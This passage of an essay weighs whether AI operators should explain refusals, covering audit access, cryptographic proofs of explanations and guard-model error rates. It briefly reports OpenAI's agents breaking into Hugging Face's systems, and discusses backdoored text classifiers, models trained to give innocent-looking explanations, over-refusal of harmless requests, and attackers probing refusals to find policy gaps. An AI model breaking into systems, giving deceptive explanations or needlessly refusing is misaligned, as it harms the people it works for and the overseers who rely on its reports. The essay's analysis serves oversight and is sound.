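Companies resist giving that access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues describe the access outsiders got after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

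Cryptography lets outsiders check some things about a model without access to it. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing the model. With each decision, it sends a *zero-knowledge proof* that it ran an agreed explanation method correctly on that model, which still stays hidden. The bank can no longer decide with one model and explain another. For small neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

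The proof guarantees that the bank calculated the explanation correctly, but not that the explanation gives the real reason. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could commit to a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. Even correctly calculated LIME explanations did poorly in Blattner and Spiess's tests on complex credit models.

There is no comparable proof for a language model's free-text reasons. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines models that classify text and explain their verdicts, including some that an attacker tampered with during training. It distinguishes three questions: whether the explanation refers to something actually in the text, whether that evidence supports the verdict, and whether it caused the verdict. Its checks gave a strong signal on the first and a partial one on the second, and it leaves the third open. The token story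 at the upload gate would satisfy the checks on the first two questions.

### The case for withholding reasons

Operators can have respectable motives for hiding their reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan mention protecting business secrets and preventing people from gaming a factor once they know it counts, as well as the less respectable motive of avoiding bad press. Gaming is a serious worry for safety systems because a good reason helps people predict the decider's other verdicts, and this helps attackers as much as honest users. Someone who collected enough detailed refusals could work out where a policy has gaps. Disclosing every reason for a denial helped most in Arunkumar V's tests, but it would also reveal the most about the policy.

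Secrecy harms people whom the system refused by mistake, because they can't clear up a misunderstanding without knowing what it was. There may be many of them. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a guard model blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest, it blocks 90 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. More than half of the vague refusals then go to people who have done nothing wrong.

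Withholding reasons also protects a policy less than it might seem to, because the verdicts reveal something about it. An attacker can send many requests and learn from which ones succeed, while a family applying for public housing may wait months for a single answer. Limiting repeated requests would slow down both the attacker and an outside auditor.

How much to disclose should depend on what people would do with the information. If a borrower pays off debt because a notice mentioned it, the loan becomes safer, so the lender loses little by being specific. US credit law also requires specific reasons, partly to discourage discrimination. Vagueness is easier to defend when people could change the fact behind a refusal without making the request safer, and when one wrongly allowed request could do great harm. A request for dangerous laboratory methods meets both conditions far more often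 than a blocked software deployment does.

None of this justifies a false reason. An operator can give a broad but true category, as Anthropic's API does with its cyber category, or admit that it is withholding the details. A false reason might mislead an attacker, but it would also mislead the 99 people the guard blocked by mistake, who are more likely than an attacker to trust it.

Vague reasons are hard to contradict, so an operator that uses them should have to keep a full record for someone independent to inspect. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets when it had companies submit the details to an authority or a court. With such a record, a security researcher who received only the word "cyber" as a reason could appeal to a reviewer, who would check the record for signs that the classifier had misread the request.
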